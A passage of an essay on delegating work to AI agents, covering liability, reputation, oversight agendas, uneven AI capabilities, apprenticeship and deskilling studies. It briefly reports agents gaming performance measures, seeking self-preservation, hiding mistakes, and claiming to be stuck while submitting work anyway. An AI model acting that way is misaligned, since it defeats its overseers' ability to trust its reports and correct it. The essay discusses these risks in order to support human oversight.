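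Some researchers would therefore give agents something to lose. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes paying a long-lived agent that works for a single principal, and using the continuation of the agent's identity as one of the incentives. The proposal has to guard against agents that game their performance measure or try to preserve themselves. Arbel and colleagues propose a company that people own and AI agents run. The company would own the computing power the agents need, and courts could make it pay damages. Agents that wanted to keep those resources for their own goals would then have a reason to obey the law.

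This could work for agents with stable, long-term goals, but the clinic manager's agents may have none beyond tonight's job. An agent with something to lose also has a reason to hide its mistakes, as human employees do. It seems risky to give agents that motive when they might not otherwise have it.

Holding companies liable for the agents they develop or deploy doesn't require the agents to want anything, but Arbel and colleagues doubt that such liability is enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, a law that could punish only Wal-Mart would not deter the employee, the one person who knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it. Similarly, even a careful developer cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes.

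Unlike Wal-Mart, however, a developer can retrain the model and replace every copy. It also sees many more failures than any one client. Suppose one job in 10,000 causes $500,000 of damage. A clinic that runs 100 jobs a year would see such a failure about once a century. A developer whose agents do a million jobs a year would see about 100 a year, and if it is liable for them, they would cost it $50 million. It would then have the evidence and the motive to find the cause.

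According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the threat of penalties backs up a human agent's duty of loyalty, but it is unclear whether a company that trains or deploys a disloyal AI agent is liable. In the European Union, consumers can claim compensation for defective products under rules updated in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*), but a proposed directive specifically on AI liability was withdrawn. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, the manager would be safer with a guarantee in her contract.

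### Track records

Reputation deters an agent's owner from cheating only if a bad reputation is hard to escape. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or cheat once and start again from a worse position. For example, suppose an agent with a good reputation earns $1,000 a month more than a newcomer. If it takes a year to win the same trust under a new name, cheating a client out of $10,000 costs about $12,000 in lost business, so the owner is better off staying honest. If it takes three months, the lost business is only about $3,000, and cheating is profitable.

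A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more to the agent. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The deposit discourages cheating but makes honest work more expensive.

A model doesn't fear for its track record, but clients can use the record to estimate how often that model version fails. In one respect the record is better evidence than a person's references, because thousands of other clients have used copies of the same model. But it may not apply to the next version. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes that an agent can outlive its model version, so the manager could be dealing with a new model under a familiar name. If an agent has done 3,000 jobs without a fault, the rule of three suggests a fault rate below 0.1%. But if the supplier changed the model 30 jobs ago, the new model's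 record only suggests a rate below 10%.

Both figures are based on the assumption that clients notice every fault. If the other clients are as unable to judge prediction programs as the clinic manager is, she can learn little from a long record of satisfied clients. Human specialists' reputations have the same weakness, but specialists are also usually known to colleagues who can judge their work.

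### Shared understanding

An experienced receptionist knows without being told not to read out a diagnosis to whoever answers the phone. Because staff share this kind of understanding, a manager can delegate with few written rules, and team theory can assume that everyone has the same goal.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026), a philosophical account, argues that overseers cannot rely on this with AI agents. It distinguishes proximal reasons, which concern a single action, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car might respond correctly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

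Their main example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers mentoring students one of her most important duties and would never have approved this pattern, though she might have approved each refusal.

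A human assistant would probably have learned about this duty from working in universities. If he hadn't, she could ask him whether he saw why it mattered, and correct him. Baum and colleagues argue that she can't rely on either with an AI agent, because it has had no professional upbringing and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions.

They propose that the overseer write down her distal reasons in a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the clinic manager, these might be:

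- Purposes: fill appointments, but put cancer follow-ups first.
- Limits on authority: never cancel an appointment.
- Considerations for cases that no rule settles: patients who are hard to reach often need care most.
- Conditions for calling her: any week in which one group of patients gets far fewer calls than usual.

She doesn't have to think of everything in advance. After each period she looks at the pattern of the agent's decisions, finds what she left out and revises the agenda. This mostly requires her to know what she wants, though somebody also has to make sure the agent responds to the agenda.

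One reply is that an AI agent already knows something about the professions, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including textbooks and professional guidelines. An agent may know the norms of medical confidentiality better than a new receptionist does, but it lacks the unwritten knowledge of these particular clinics. Conversation may also be more informative than Baum and colleagues suggest. Arbel and colleagues cite a finding by Dillon Plunkett and others that language models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions.

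But an agent may describe its reasons correctly and still act differently, as when agents wrote that they were stuck and then submitted their work anyway. A correction made in conversation may also be lost when the agent starts its next job, unless somebody writes it down. The reply therefore supports talking to agents but not relying on what they say.

The manager can test an agent's understanding in a way she could hardly test a person's. Baum and colleagues use a definition on which a system tracks a reason if a different reason would make it behave differently. She could give one copy of the agent an agenda that puts cancer follow-ups first and another copy an agenda that puts flu jabs first, then give both the same list of patients and ask whom to phone. If both copies give the same answer, the agent isn't tracking her priorities, even if it says it is.

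### Difficulty depends on who does the work

In the models of exception handling, everyone finds the same problems hard, so it makes sense for a manager to take the hard cases and leave the routine ones to her workers. AI agents may fail on different cases from the ones that look hard to her.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patient records look routine to the manager and 100 look hard. She takes the 100 hard ones and gets them all right. The table shows how many errors a human clerk and an agent would have made on each kind.

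| | Errors on routine-looking records | Errors on hard-looking records | Errors left after the manager takes the hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 9 | 40 | 9 of 49 |
| AI agent | 36 | 10 | 36 of 46 |

The agent makes slightly fewer errors than the clerk overall. But the same rule takes the manager the same amount of time and prevents only 22% of the agent's errors, compared with 82% of the clerk's. Suppose 30 of the agent's 36 errors on routine-looking records occur in 60 records from one clinic, which enters cancellations as zero-minute appointments. If the manager knew this, she could check those 60 records and prevent three times as many errors as she would by taking the 100 hard ones.

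*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why average scores don't reveal such gaps. It compares an AI model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly trust the bridge if she relied on the 5-metre figure.

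With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average falls to 3.4. The bridge is now safe enough for this user, but 80% of the distance she covers is still on the longer spans. A user who can see the pylons can benefit even from the first bridge, by using only the short spans. Gans shows that learning the pylons' locations from experience can be slow when tasks differ in many ways. His example also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. A clinic that mostly handles common tasks might do better than the calculated average.

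Real AI systems still perform unevenly across tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their capabilities "jagged" and notes that simple errors can derail them in projects with many steps. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that month none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The gap is even wider for physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

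*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems also fail in different ways from people, who often notice that something is going wrong and recover. People's intuitions about how an AI system's performance on one task carries over to another are therefore badly wrong. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) suggests measuring the underlying abilities instead and comparing them with what each task requires, just as we can predict that an athlete who can jump two metres will fail at three. The manager could use this comparison to decide which jobs to keep away from an agent, but probably not to discover that one clinic records cancellations in an odd way. To find that out, she needs to check a random sample of the routine records and keep a list of where the errors were.

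### Where future overseers learn

The models of exception handling assume that somebody has learned to solve the hard cases. In many professions, people learn this by doing routine work for an expert. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens when machines take over some of that work.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice learns by working alongside an expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert who produces anything must get *N* units of routine work done. Machines can do *I* of these, so the expert hires *N* − *I* novices. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no money and cannot borrow, so they can offer only their labour.

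Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each project needs five units of routine work. If machines do one unit, an expert running a project hires four novices, so the 25 best experts train all 100. If machines do three units, the expert hires only two, so the 50 best experts train them. Every novice still has a job, and output rises at first because more experts are producing. But half the novices now learn from experts who were previously not good enough to train anyone.

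The effect accumulates over generations. If experts' skills follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of the rest, the model implies that skill grows in each generation by a factor of:

(*N* − *I*)^(1/α)

Here α is larger when fewer people are far more skilled than the rest. If α is 4, skill grows by 41% per generation when each expert trains four novices and by 19% when each trains two.

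Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and train more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence comes from employment figures, and no study yet tracks which experts the displaced novices went on to work for. In the basic model, novices also can learn only from experts, not from other sources such as an AI model.

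Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, study the bargain between one expert and one apprentice. For example, a law firm trains a junior lawyer, who pays for the training by doing routine work for less than it is worth. AI makes that work less valuable, but it can also make a fully trained lawyer more productive. The net effect depends on the ratio between the output of a fully trained person and that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

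Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a firm could estimate this ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If these are worth $300 and $100 an hour, the ratio is 3 and the model guarantees that the apprenticeship survives. If AI's output alone rises to $150 an hour and the trained person's stays the same, the ratio falls to 2, and the apprenticeship might survive but is no longer guaranteed to. Possible remedies include loans or grants for training, and universities that train students until they are immediately more useful than AI alone.

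### Do overseers lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how well experienced doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study compared two periods, another change between them could explain part of the fall.

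A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
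|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards, after adjusting for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so the trial nearly rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI.

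Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their examinations when the researchers measured how they did without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear when doctors stop using AI. If so, an overseer who uses AI every day could still lack the skill she needs on the day it fails.

People who are still learning may be at greater risk. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, especially if they used the AI passively. An overseer needs these skills to check code that an agent has written.

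Some evidence also suggests that overseers can learn while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after it was introduced, and those who were already good at finding growths improved faster. They might have improved anyway with three more years of practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on how people were using an AI assistant led them to hand less of their thinking to it. It also notes that assistants that guide users with questions instead of giving answers can prevent skill loss, but that earlier studies had not shown that people learn more with them than without AI.

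General training in AI may not be enough, since Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. The review recommends measuring how well clinicians do both with and without AI. To do this, the clinic manager could have the head nurse choose whom to phone before seeing the program's list, one day each month. Comparing both lists with the patients who missed their appointments would show whether the nurse's judgement is fading, and might reveal patients the program regularly overlooks.
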